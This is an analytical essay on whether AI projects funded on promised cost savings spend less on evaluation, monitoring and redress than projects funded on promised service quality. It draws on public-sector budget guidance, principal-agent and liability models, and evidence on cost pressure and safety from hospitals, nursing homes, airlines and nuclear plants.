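# Cost-saving and service-quality justifications as predictors of safety spending in AI projects

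## The question and how it could be tested

Anyone who wants funding for an AI project in a government department or a large company has to make a budget case, a document or argument that sets out what the project will cost and what the organisation will get in return. Most budget cases for AI mainly promise either to save the organisation money or to improve the service it provides. It is an open question whether the choice of promise predicts how much the organisation then spends on testing the system, monitoring it in use and correcting its mistakes. The two may be linked because money spent on these checks reduces the saving. The question matters more as AI improves, because once a system does most of the work cheaply, the people who check it may be the largest cost left to cut.

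### One system, two budget cases

A hypothetical benefits agency decides 400,000 claims a year and wants a system that reads each claim and recommends an award or a refusal. The system would cost £5 million a year to run. In one version of the budget case, the agency promises to do without 250 caseworkers at £40,000 each, which saves £10 million a year, or £5 million after paying for the system. In the other, it promises to cut the share of wrong decisions from 6% to 4%, or 8,000 fewer wrong decisions a year. The software is the same in both versions, but the agency needs quite different checks to show that it kept its promise.

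| | Promise: 250 fewer staff | Promise: 8,000 fewer wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before launch | Minutes per claim, old process against new | Error rate of human decisions, then of the system on the same claims |
| Monitoring in use | Posts closed, claims per caseworker | Experienced staff re-decide a regular sample of claims |
| Appeals | No line, unless the agency expects extra appeals to cost it money | Staff count overturned decisions as errors, but need no bigger appeals office |

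Suppose the agency now considers a team of 25 reviewers, costing £1 million a year. The team would use up a fifth of the net saving under the staffing promise, while under the accuracy promise it would be how the agency finds out whether the system worked. The appeals row shows how the accuracy promise could also reduce safety spending, since an agency that expects fewer wrong decisions could use that expectation to argue for a smaller appeals office.

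Official guidance contains the same split. Under the UK Government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), officials value staff savings by multiplying the estimated time AI will save on each task by average pay. They value fewer wrong decisions by multiplying the fall in the number of errors after automation by either the cost of redoing each decision or the effect of an error on the person who receives it. Staff savings can be calculated from task times and pay records, but counting errors requires somebody to establish which decisions were wrong, starting before the system is introduced. If officials value an error only by the cost of redoing the decision, they count no cost when a claimant gives up after a wrongful refusal.

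A different chapter of the framework covers moving people from phone and post to online services. Under its method, officials leave the cost of appeals out of the cost per transaction to keep figures consistent between services. This method does not apply to AI as such, but if the hypothetical agency borrowed it, the agency would report the same saving even if appeals doubled.

A cost-saving project can still include checks. HM Treasury's *Guidance on Developing Business Cases for Projects and Programmes* (2026) requires officials to include monitoring and evaluation costs in both the economic case, which weighs costs and benefits to society, and the financial case, which covers affordability and excludes wider social costs. Errors can also be expensive for the agency, so an agency seeking savings has its own reasons to catch overpayments, but weaker reasons to catch underpayments.

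### What the terms cover

A cost-saving justification is a budget case whose main promised benefit is lower spending, fewer staff or more money recovered. A service-quality justification is one whose main promised benefit is better, fairer, safer or more accessible service. In *AI in the public sector*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, makes much the same distinction between claims about efficiency or productivity and claims about quality. In the Treasury's list of reasons for spending, efficiency and economy are cost-saving reasons, and effectiveness is a service-quality reason. Two other reasons on the list, complying with a law and replacing an expiring contract, fit neither category.

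Saved staff time is hard to classify as a cost saving because it may or may not turn into money. The UK Government puts the potential gain from AI in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year, of which only £1.1 billion is cost reductions and £5.2 billion is staff time. The distinction matters because once a saving has been entered in an agency's budget, the project must deliver it, and the agency cannot easily spend that money on reviewers later. If the project has only freed caseworkers' time, the agency can more easily use some of that time for review.

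Safety spending is the total money and staff time that an organisation gives to evaluation, monitoring and redress. Evaluation means testing whether a system is accurate, fair and lawful, either before anyone uses it or in a formal study afterwards. Monitoring means continuing to check the system while it is in use, including through human review of its outputs. Redress allows a person harmed by a decision to get an explanation, appeal, have the decision corrected and receive compensation.

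All three appear in US federal policy. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires them for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies must test such systems before deployment, monitor them with periodic human review where feasible, and offer the people affected a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

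These definitions are narrower than ordinary budget language. The Treasury uses "monitoring" to mean tracking whether a project is going as planned, which could involve only counting closed posts. The checklist in the Australian Government's *Appendix 2* includes checks for bias and for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as circumstances change) alongside projections of return on investment. A budget line called "evaluation" can therefore pay for a good deal of work that doesn't include re-examining refused claims.

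### Mixed reasons and doubtful ones

Real projects are harder than invented ones to classify as either cost-saving or service-improving. The OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI* examined 200 government uses of AI and found that most could yield several benefits at once. In one of the UK Government's examples, Citizens Advice Scotland brought in an AI system that cut annual costs from £500,000 to under £30,000 and waiting times from 24 hours to under a minute. Ada Lovelace Institute researchers, writing in the Global Government Forum's *Measuring up*, found signs that social workers' transcription tools save time and potentially improve care. The definitions above classify a project by its *main* promised benefit, so someone has to judge which benefit that is.

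The stated reason for a project may also not be the real one. Applicants write what funders want to read, and Connected by Data's *Saving money with AI in the UK public sector* (2025) refers to a "requirement for short term cashable savings". The evidence available to applicants favours the same kind of justification. *Policymakers urged to scrutinise AI productivity claims* (Eichler, 2026) reports an Ada Lovelace Institute finding that most productivity studies look narrowly at time or cost. Some projects have hardly any reason behind them. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, officials admitted that federal bodies had not always adopted AI out of a clear need, and that automation's popularity had made it attractive. Project teams filling in Canada's questionnaire at that time could name a business driver,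 such as lower transaction costs or better decisions, without having to justify the choice.

The justifications for a project can also multiply over time. Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto spent nearly a year and a half observing a Finnish team building an AI tool for benefits specialists. According to the University of Eastern Finland's *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, the team defended the tool with nine different justifications, including efficiency, cost savings, staff well-being and fairness, while the tool kept falling short on accuracy. A researcher coding the project's main justification might well get a different answer depending on which month's documents they used.

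Careless labelling of projects as cost-saving or service-quality makes any real difference in their safety spending harder to detect, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that none exists. The stated reason may still be worth using, because the finance department will hold the project team to the figure in the budget, whatever the team privately hoped for.

### Three possible measures

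The most direct measure is safety spending as a share of lifetime cost, which the Treasury calls whole life cost and which runs from the start of a project through operation to decommissioning. In the invented agency, £1 million of review on top of a £5 million system is a sixth of annual running costs. If the supplier halved its price, the share would rise to nearly 29%, even though the agency checked no more claims. The share also leaves out costs that fall on other organisations, such as the time of a tribunal or charity. It can miss shared facilities too, because US agencies may extend an existing appeals process to cover AI decisions instead of paying for a new one. There is no official benchmark for the share. The Treasury sets no fixed proportion for evaluation and asks only that the budget suit the project's cost and risk, with more for new and untested proposals.

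Data on whether safeguards exist are easier to collect, such as whether the agency tested the system, whether anyone monitors it, and whether people can appeal. But a reviewer who reads 20 decisions a year and a team that reads 20,000 would both be recorded as "yes". Horton (2026), in *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance*, reports the institute's warning that the UK government still lacks ways to measure whether AI oversight works.

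Missing answers can be just as misleading. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) tracks the public lists in which US agencies describe their AI. Of 272 uses that agencies had classed as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 44 fell outside the high-impact category in 2025, and agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. On four questions that applied in both years, one agency supplied 89% of the answers that newly appeared. A change in the record may therefore reflect how one agency filled in its forms rather than any change in the AI systems.

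The remaining measure is the weight given to safety in procurement scoring. A public buyer typically gives competing bids marks for price and quality, and the marks reserved for testing, audit access or error correction show what the buyer valued before it awarded the contract. This measure doesn't cover systems that an agency builds itself, or what the buyer later spends on its own reviewers. Published weights can also overstate the importance of safety. If every bidder gets nearly full marks for testing, price decides the contract whatever its nominal weight, and the Treasury intends the final round of offers to focus on price.

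### Prediction, cause and the rival explanations

A project's justification can predict its safety spending without causing it. Prediction is enough for an auditor who has time to inspect only ten of two hundred systems. If cost-saving projects tend to have weak safeguards, for whatever reason, the auditor should inspect those projects first. A finance ministry that wants to rewrite its rules for budget cases needs to know whether the justification itself affects spending, so it must ask whether the same project in the same agency would have spent more on safety if it had been funded on a different justification.

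Five other factors could produce the same pattern: the task's risk, the project's stage of development, the organisation's wealth and skill, its legal duties, and the vendor's control over the system.

Riskiness is the most innocent of these. Many projects that promise savings automate dull work such as re-keying forms, which needs only light checking, and the Office of Management and Budget tells agencies to keep safeguards proportionate to risk. Legal duties also make safeguards change abruptly at set risk thresholds. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a project needs peer review once its impact level reaches 2. The level comes from the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that Canadian federal bodies must complete and publish for automated decision systems. Two projects on either side of the threshold will differ in their reviews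 regardless of how they were justified to funders.

A project's stage of development could bias the comparison in either direction. US agencies may exempt small, short pilots from the minimum safeguards, and the OECD's *Implementation challenges that hinder the strategic use of AI in government* describes many government uses of AI that are experiments or pilots. If service-quality projects are more often pilots, a comparison that ignores stage would make them look careless about safety.

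An agency's wealth and skill are harder to control for. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, expects well-funded US agencies to be able to build their own safeguards, while smaller ones may struggle. An underfunded agency has more reason to promise savings and less money to spend on checks. A cost-saving justification would then predict low safety spending even though the lack of money caused both.

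Vendor control could also explain low safety spending. When a supplier keeps its model and code to itself, the buyer can only test from outside, by sending queries and examining the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and waiting for results. But an agency may have bought a closed product because it was cheap. In that case, vendor control is one way the search for savings lowers safety spending, and a researcher who adjusted for it would remove part of the effect under study.

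A fair test would compare projects of similar risk and maturity that have the same legal duties and are preferably in the same agency. An even better test would use a case where a funder switched between requiring promises of cost savings and promises of better service, for reasons unrelated to the projects.

### Why failures alone mislead

The best-documented public algorithms are the ones that went badly wrong, because courts and inquiries produce documents. Counting these failures is weak evidence of whether a project's justification matters. If 80 of 100 projects were justified by savings and 20 by better service, and one in ten of each kind failed, eight of the ten failures would be cost-saving projects even though the justification made no difference. To compare rates, a researcher also needs data on savings projects that kept good safeguards and service projects that did not.

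Some failures also go uncounted. The Finnish team, for example, treated repeated breakdowns as expected steps in learning and continued its project. Collections of government AI projects may instead be slanted toward successes, because they depend partly on what governments choose to submit. The OECD raises this possibility about its own 200 cases. A well-documented failure can still show how a promised saving displaced a safeguard, but not how often that happens.

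We found no study that groups AI projects by justification and compares their safety spending. The available evidence is indirect. Some comes from economic theory, including a small formal model, and from natural experiments in other industries that came under cost pressure. The evidence on AI itself comes from histories of failed and better-run public algorithms, government audits, public inventories and surveys.

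## What economic theory predicts

The hypothetical benefits agency can count the jobs it cuts far more easily than the claims it wrongly refuses. Economists have two standard models of this kind of problem, one about employees and one about contractors. Both predict too little checking when savings are easy to see and harm is hard to see.

### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does the work and divides their attention among several tasks. For an AI project the principal might be the finance department and the agent the project team. The principal pays the agent α₁ for each unit of measured results on task 1 and α₂ on task 2. The agent puts efforts t₁ and t₂ into the tasks at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and keeps working on each until

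α₁ = C₁ and α₂ = C₂

where C₁ is the cost to the agent of slightly more effort on task 1, and C₂ the same for task 2. In words, people work at each task until a bit more effort costs them as much as it earns them.

If nobody can measure task 2, α₂ is zero. The agent may still do some of it, because Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point. But if the two tasks compete for the same hours, a higher reward for task 1 makes each hour on task 2 more costly to the agent. When the hours are fully interchangeable, any reward at all for task 1 drives effort on task 2 to zero. A principal who can measure task 1 perfectly, and still wants some effort on both tasks, should therefore set

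α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of slightly more effort on tasks 1 and 2. C₁₂ is how quickly task 2 gets harder as the agent does more of task 1, and C₂₂ is how quickly task 2 gets harder as the agent does more of it. If B₁ is 10, B₂ is 8 and C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half, the best reward for task 1 is 6, although the work is worth 10. In one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's examples, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that attention, the homeowner does best to pay a fixed price with no bonus for punctuality.

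A savings target strongly rewards the measurable task. The finance department could weaken the target, pay to measure wrong decisions, or split the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that when two people divide tasks, one should get those that are hardest to measure and the other those that are easiest. The agency could apply this by putting its 25 reviewers under a manager who has no savings target. Splitting the work helps less when a caseworker must approve the system's recommendations both quickly and carefully, since the same person can always trade care for speed.

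The formula also allows the opposite result. If work on task 1 makes task 2 easier, C₁₂ is negative, and the best reward in the example above rises from 6 to 14. This could happen if the logs that show how long each claim took also contained the evidence that reviewers need. But every pound that the agency spends on reviewers' salaries reduces the saving by a pound.

### Contracts that cannot specify quality

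Agencies buy much of their AI from outside, which brings in the second model. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should run a service itself and when it should hire a contractor. The contract covers a basic service but cannot anticipate everything. The contractor can put effort e into cutting costs, which saves c(e) and lowers the quality of the service by b(e). The right amount of cost-cutting for society satisfies

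c′(e) − b′(e) = 1

where c′ is the extra saving from slightly more effort, b′ is the extra loss of quality, and 1 is the cost of the effort itself. A contractor who keeps the savings, and leaves the government to bear the loss of quality, instead chooses

c′(e) = 1

The contractor ignores b′, the quality lost with each extra unit of cost-cutting effort, and so cuts too far, since each further round of cuts saves less than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that effort e saves c(e) = 4√e and reduces quality by b(e) = e, in millions of pounds. Society does best at e = 1, where the saving is £4 million and the lost quality and the effort cost £1 million each. The contractor continues to e = 4, because its own profit rises from £3 million to £4 million. The saving doubles to £8 million, but the lost quality and the effort now cost £4 million each, so society's net gain is zero.

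The contractor can do all this without breaking the contract. Hart and colleagues applied the model to private prisons, where the accreditation body had 463 standards but mostly required prisons to have written rules, without fixing their content. One company won the contract for a detention centre in New Jersey partly by assuming low wages. The contract specified what types of workers to hire, but the company could still employ guards who had previously guarded goods in warehouses. It did break the contract on training. A riot followed in 1995. This is a single, notorious case, but an AI contract could leave a similar gap if it required human review of every refusal without specifying how long the reviewer should spend.

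Burnat and Davidson's model in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) gives a similar result for AI vendors. A vendor may do just enough to meet the standard that buyers can observe, but reduce harm by less than would be best for society. Harm can then persist despite good paperwork and standardised tests. The problem is worse because buyers who discover it later have to pay to switch vendors.

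In Hart and colleagues' model, a contractor keeps half the gain from any improvement in quality, while a public employee gets at most half and usually less. Contractors therefore always have lower costs, but their quality may be better or worse. The result depends on who keeps the savings and who bears the harm, so a government department that keeps its own savings and needs nobody's approval for its cuts has the same incentives as a contractor.

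### How much checking an organisation would buy

Neither model gives an amount of safety spending, but a simpler one can. Suppose an organisation chooses its safety spending, s, to minimise

s + λH·exp(−ks)

H is the harm that the system's errors would cause without any checks, and exp(−ks) is the fraction of it that remains after spending s. The number k measures how effective the checks are. The weight on harm, λ, is the share of the harm that counts as a cost to the organisation. The organisation should keep spending until the last pound prevents exactly one pound of the harm that it counts, which gives

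s* = ln(λkH) / k, or zero if that is negative.

Purely as an illustration, if H is £20 million a year and k is 0.5 per million pounds, the first £1 million of checking prevents £7.9 million of harm and the fourth prevents £1.8 million.

| Weight on harm (λ) | Safety spending (s*) | Remaining harm | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £4.6 million | £2 million | £6.6 million |
| 0.25 | £1.8 million | £8 million | £9.8 million |
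| 0.1 | zero | £20 million | £20 million |

Each halving of λ reduces safety spending by about £1.4 million, until spending reaches zero. In the bottom row, the first pound spent on checking would prevent £10 of harm, but the organisation counts only £1 of that, so it has no reason to spend anything.

In this model, a project's justification affects safety spending by changing λ. When the benefits agency promises to cut jobs, it counts the harm from a wrongful refusal only if that harm costs it money, through an appeal, a repeat claim or compensation. If a quarter of the harm falls on the agency in these ways, λ is 0.25. When the agency promises fewer wrong decisions, it has agreed to count them all, so λ should be closer to 1. The link between justification and λ is an assumption that the model can't test. A conscientious manager may care about wrongful refusals whatever the budget case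 promised.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) uses the same device. In its model, firms that deploy AI agents decide how much to verify the agents' work but bear only a fraction ϑ of the social cost of failures. That fraction falls towards zero where liability is weak, enforcement is lax, or harms are diffuse and delayed. Wrongful refusals scattered among thousands of claimants are a very diffuse harm. The zero in the table has an older precedent. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Shavell pointed out that someone with assets of $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, and proved that people with few enough assets will take no care at all.

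The Gordon-Loeb model of cybersecurity spending also gives an upper limit that doesn't depend on guessing k. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) summarises the result. For the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best level of spending never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. The same limit applies to the exponential curve used here, with λH as the loss. An organisation that counts only £2 million of a £20 million harm will therefore never spend more than about £740,000 on preventing it, however good the checks become.

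Low spending is hard to interpret, though, because λ and H enter the formula only as a product. An organisation that counted all the harm but believed there was only £5 million of it would also spend £1.8 million. So a researcher who sees a £1.8 million budget cannot tell whether the organisation ignores most of the harm, has never tested the system and underestimates the harm, or runs a low-risk system. Measuring the remaining harm would distinguish the low-risk system, where it is £2 million, from the other two cases, where it is £8 million.

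The value of k can change too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) cites work by Bastani and Cachon in which, under certain payment schemes, the cost of keeping human reviewers attentive rises rapidly as the AI gets more accurate.

### A promised saving as a hard limit

So far the organisation has been free to choose how much it spends on safety. Suppose instead that the project saves £12 million gross and costs £7 million to run, and that the finance department has already budgeted for a net saving of £3 million. That leaves at most £2 million for safety.

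An organisation that counts all the harm wants to spend £4.6 million, but the limit now prevents it. Its remaining harm rises from £2 million to £7.4 million, and another pound spent on checking would prevent £3.70 of harm. The limit doesn't affect an organisation with λ at 0.25, which wanted to spend only £1.8 million and leaves £8 million of harm. Under the promise, an organisation that counts all the harm therefore leaves almost as much of it as one that counts a quarter. If real projects are anything like this, whether a saving is already in the budget may matter more than how much the people running the project worry about errors.

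If running costs overrun from £7 million to £8 million, safety spending has to fall to £1 million and remaining harm rises to £12.1 million. If running costs reach £9 million, nothing is left for safety. Spending on reviewers is the easiest to cut because the supplier has a contract and the finance department has its £3 million. Robodebt, the Australian government's automated scheme for recovering supposed welfare overpayments, was one project that had to deliver a promised saving.

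A service-quality project can face the same limit on safety spending if it has a fixed grant and its costs overrun. But if it promised fewer wrong decisions, it still has to pay for some evaluation to show that it delivered them. A cost-saving project has more room for safety spending if its funder accepts a smaller saving or defines the promised saving as what remains after safety costs.

### When the prediction fails or reverses

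The clearest exception is an error that costs the organisation its own money, such as an overpayment, for which λ is close to 1 even in a project that exists purely to save money. A wrongful refusal that nobody challenges lowers the organisation's spending, so its effective weight is below zero. A savings project may therefore spend heavily on monitoring but check only for overpayments. Comparisons of safety spending should also cover which errors are monitored, because the total would not show this.

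The prediction should be weaker for AI products that people buy and can judge for themselves. Hart and colleagues note that where customers can judge quality and choose among competing suppliers, a supplier that cuts quality has to accept a lower price, so it takes b′ into account. That doesn't help people claiming benefits, who can't switch to another agency, or job applicants rejected by a company's software, who aren't the customers and can't choose a different product.

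Courts can raise λ by making organisations pay for harm. In the model, raising λ from 0.25 to 0.5 increases safety spending from £1.8 million to £3.2 million. A legal standard of care can increase spending further. Shavell showed that a negligence rule gives a stronger incentive, because an injurer who takes proper care escapes liability entirely. In the model, if the law required £4.6 million of checking and excused any organisation that did it, an organisation would comply once λ passed about 0.37. If it had to pay for that share of the harm whether or not it had done the checking, it would spend only £2.6 million.

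How well this works depends on who is liable. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), current rules hold the human supervisor who approves the last step liable, but not the designer of the component that caused the error, so the designer has too little reason to prevent it. Making the AI provider liable may not increase safety investment. In the model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), provider liability raises investment directly but lowers it indirectly, and the provider may pass the cost on in higher fees without changing its investment. The effect of liability on public agencies is also uncertain, because they pay damages out of public money and their leaders answer to voters.

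Liability can even reduce monitoring. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how organisations bury the findings of investigations to avoid creating evidence of their own negligence. There is some evidence of this from cyber insurance. An agency that fears lawsuits might spend more on preventing errors and less on finding out how many it makes.

*Whose Risks Count?* (2026) matched AI incidents to the securities filings of the companies involved and found that the filings covered half of the incidents. They covered system failures far more often than social harms, and the results suggest that disclosure catches up with incidents only where someone can hold the company to account. Disclosing a risk is very different from spending money on it, but a low λ would produce this pattern.

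Auditing the savings could reverse the prediction, depending on what the auditor counts. If the auditor only confirms that the posts have closed, the agency comes under more pressure to meet its savings target. If the auditor also subtracts the cost of appeals, repeat work and compensation, and re-decides a sample of refusals, the agency needs most of the monitoring that an accuracy promise would have required. Independent audit rights have a similar effect on vendors in Burnat and Davidson's model, because they make enforcement more likely.

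Finally, a promise of better service may be a promise of something easy to measure, such as speed. Suppose the agency promises decisions in six days instead of six weeks. This is a service-quality justification, but days are as easy to count as posts, and every review adds days. Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument then applies in full to the service project. Their leading example also involves a measure of quality. It is the proposal to pay teachers by their students' test scores, and they mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving students the answers.

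Satisfaction scores and complaint counts have a different flaw. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) showed that officials may give in to unjustified demands to avoid complaints, and that bureaucracies may respond by ignoring legitimate complaints and delaying decisions. A low complaint count could therefore result from good decisions, from officials giving in too easily or from an agency ignoring complaints. Comparing savings projects with service projects is a fair test only if the service projects promised fewer wrong decisions. Theory gives no reason to expect projects that promised faster decisions to spend more on safety than projects that promised savings.

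## Cost pressure and safety in other industries

Economic theory predicts that organisations will neglect safety when savings are easy to see and harm is not. Researchers can test this in other industries, because regulators and health services have counted infections, injuries, deaths and accidents for decades while cost pressure varied. Most of the evidence fits the prediction. The main exception is US nuclear power, where an unsafe plant stops earning money.

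### Hospital cleaning and nursing homes

In 1983 the British government told hospitals to put cleaning, catering and laundry out to competitive tender to save money. This is the closest case in this section to a cost-saving justification. *Outsourcing cleaning services increases MRSA incidence* (Toffolutti, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) used data from 2010 to 2014 to compare bloodstream infections with MRSA, a bacterium that resists common antibiotics, at 51 English hospital trusts that outsourced their cleaning and 75 that kept it in-house.

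Among hospital trusts matched by region, size and complexity, there were 1.34 infections per 100,000 bed-days where contractors did the cleaning and 1.05 where hospital staff did, a difference of 28%. Outsourced cleaning cost £2,894 per bed each year, compared with £3,130 for in-house cleaning. The outsourcing trusts also had slightly fewer cleaners, and their staff were a little less likely to report that handwashing materials were always available.

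The main weakness is that trusts chose whether to outsource. Only four switched in either direction during the period, too few for a before-and-after comparison. Older inspection data showed no sign that the outsourcing trusts had already been dirtier. But when Toffolutti and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for self-selection, the estimate stayed about the same size but became too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

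Staffing alone probably can't explain the difference either. The staffing gap was about one cleaner for every 140 beds. *Measuring the effect of enhanced cleaning in a UK hospital* (Dancer, White and colleagues, 2009) describes a trial that gave each of two wards an extra cleaner for six months in turn. MRSA infections fell by 27%, according to Toffolutti and colleagues, and the benefit disappeared when the cleaner left. But an extra cleaner on one ward is a much bigger change than one for every 140 beds. If outsourcing did cause the extra infections, poorer work or poorer coordination between cleaners and nurses was probably part of the cause.

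A difference of 0.29 infections per 100,000 bed-days comes to about one extra infection a year for every 945 full beds. Across that many beds, the outsourcing trusts spent about £223,000 less on cleaning. A manager who counted only these infections might well defend outsourcing. But the calculation leaves out every other infection that dirty wards cause, and Toffolutti and colleagues had no data on the cost of treatment or lawsuits, so they could not work out whether the hospitals saved money overall.

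The evidence from US nursing homes is stronger. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,674 nursing homes that such firms bought between 2000 and 2017. It used records of 4.2 million patients on short stays paid for by Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people. In a before-and-after comparison with other homes, deaths during the stay or the following 90 days rose by only about 2%.

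That comparison would hide any harm, because the homes started admitting healthier patients after they changed hands. Gupta and colleagues instead compared patients by whether they lived closer to a private equity home than to another home. Patients usually go to a home near where they live, and this difference in distance has almost nothing to do with how ill they are. The researchers estimated that going to a private equity home raised the risk of death by about 2 percentage points, or 11%. They calculate that this amounts to about 22,500 extra deaths over twelve years.

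Changes in staffing may explain how this happened. Nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient-day after the buyouts. The homes increased staffing of registered nurses, who handle the most medical parts of the job, and seem to have maintained quality for the sickest patients. Meanwhile, interest payments more than tripled.

The distance method accounts for which patients go to which home, but not for which homes investors buy. Investors tended to buy larger, more urban homes with lower quality ratings. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the analysis with false, earlier sale dates, they found little or no effect, so the homes do not seem to have been getting worse before the sales. Even so, the results may not apply to homes that investors did not buy. The effect may also depend on competition. Gupta and colleagues cite work by Gandhi, Song and Upadrashta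 in which private equity owners increased nurse staffing in competitive markets and reduced it in concentrated ones. This is roughly what Hart and colleagues' model would predict, since a home with nearby rivals has more to lose by cutting quality.

### Targets that firms only just meet

Stock analysts forecast companies' quarterly earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses the forecast. eBay's fell 22% after it missed by one cent in late 2004. *Earnings expectations and employee safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) examines what managers do under this pressure. It uses US workplace injury records from 2002 to 2011 to compare firms that met their forecast, or beat it by no more than two cents, with firms that missed it or beat it by more.

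Caskey and Ozel reported in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that firms that only just met earnings expectations had injury rates about 12% higher than other firms. The data covered 868 firms, and the estimates ranged from 5% to 15%, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings*. Injuries rose both where these firms cut discretionary spending and where each employee produced more. Companies don't publish what they spend on safety, so the study used discretionary spending as a rough substitute, which also includes sales and administration.

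Caskey and Ozel had to infer pressure from whether a firm met its forecast. A firm that missed by one cent was presumably under as much pressure as one that met its forecast exactly, but it was placed in the comparison group. The study is therefore better evidence about firms that did what was needed to reach a target than about all firms that had one.

The study's most useful finding for AI is that the link between earnings pressure and injuries was weaker where injuries cost the firm more. This was true in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance premiums more, and in firms that depend on government contracts, since governments often restrict or exclude bidders with poor safety records. The link was also weaker in industries with strong unions. Among firms under pressure, injury rates were 4.8% lower in states with high premiums than in those with low ones.

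Outside scrutiny may help too. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) reports that firms followed by more analysts have fewer injuries and that their managers are more likely to discuss safety on earnings calls. Analysts' forecasts put pressure on managers to cut costs, but their scrutiny may also discourage cuts that endanger workers.

UCLA Anderson Review also describes research from 2020 in which workplaces became safer in the two years after private equity firms bought public companies. This weakens the case that private equity ownership in itself caused the nursing home deaths. One explanation is that the new owners no longer have quarterly forecasts to meet and want a clean safety record to show the next buyer. Injuries to workers also raise insurance premiums. By contrast, earlier research found that nursing homes' published quality ratings had little or no effect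 on demand, so a home can get worse without losing many patients.

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986 and compared each airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, with its accidents the following year. Margins 7.6 percentage points higher were associated with 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

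This basic estimate falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The relationship was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own average over time, which makes it less likely that good management explains both profits and safety. Rose found no clear effect for the six largest airlines, perhaps because they could borrow more easily or federal inspectors watched them more closely. Rose had no data on safety spending, so the study can't show that less profitable airlines cut maintenance or training.

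In a later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007, described by Brigham Young University, Madsen found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its goal. Each 10% deviation from the goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. This implies that an airline doing very badly should be relatively safe, whereas Rose's evidence implies that it should be especially dangerous. The findings may differ partly because the studies cover different periods and airlines.

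Madsen's result matches Caskey and Ozel's. In both, the danger is greatest where a small cut could decide whether the organisation hits its target. If the same applies to promised savings in AI projects, a project that is £40,000 short has a strong reason to drop one reviewer, but a project that is £5 million short does not, because it would miss the target anyway. An auditor looking for weakened checks might do better to start with projects that only just delivered their savings than with those that fell far short.

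### Reactors that earn nothing when they stop

Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved at US nuclear reactors after regulated utilities sold them to independent companies. The utilities sold about half of the country's reactors in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as electricity markets opened to competition, and critics worried that the new owners would cut corners on safety. Hausman compared the sold reactors with those that stayed under price regulation, before and after the sales.

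Emergency shutdowns, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure all fell at the reactors that changed owners, even though these plants were producing more electricity than before, which might be expected to lead to more accidents. The estimates are noisy because such events are rare.

Hausman attributes this to the revenue a reactor loses when it shuts down. Nuclear plants are expensive to build but cheap to run, so in a competitive market each hour of operation brings in far more than it costs. Suppose a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns $25 more per megawatt-hour than it costs to run. Each day it is shut loses $600,000, so a 20-day shutdown costs $12 million before any repairs. Spending $4 million a year on better maintenance would pay for itself if it prevented one such shutdown every three years. A regulated utility had less incentive to prevent shutdowns because its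 prices were based on its costs.

The new owners were therefore under more pressure to make money, which also gave them a reason to prevent ordinary failures. In the formal model's terms, the weight on harm, λ, was high for any fault that stopped the reactor.

The size of the improvement is disputed. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, Lei and Tsai (2019) corrected what they considered errors in the data and methods of this research and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, this research shows no sign that competition made the reactors less safe, which was the original fear.

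A bigger problem is that an emergency shutdown is lost output as well as a safety event, so a profit-seeking owner would try to prevent one even with no interest in safety. Shutdown counts are therefore weaker evidence about equipment that only matters in a disaster. Hausman accepts that nobody can measure the risk of a catastrophe directly, and points out that owners' limited liability for one leaves them with too little reason to prevent it. The mechanism also depends on a regulator that can close an unsafe plant, and it may fail at a plant that is about to close, because the owner has no future profits to protect.

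### The missing experiment

We found no experiment that gave some managers or officials a cost goal and others a quality goal, then measured how much they spent on checks. The hospital trial by Dancer and colleagues varied the amount of cleaning, so it supports a link between safety spending and harm, but it can't show what leads managers to spend less.

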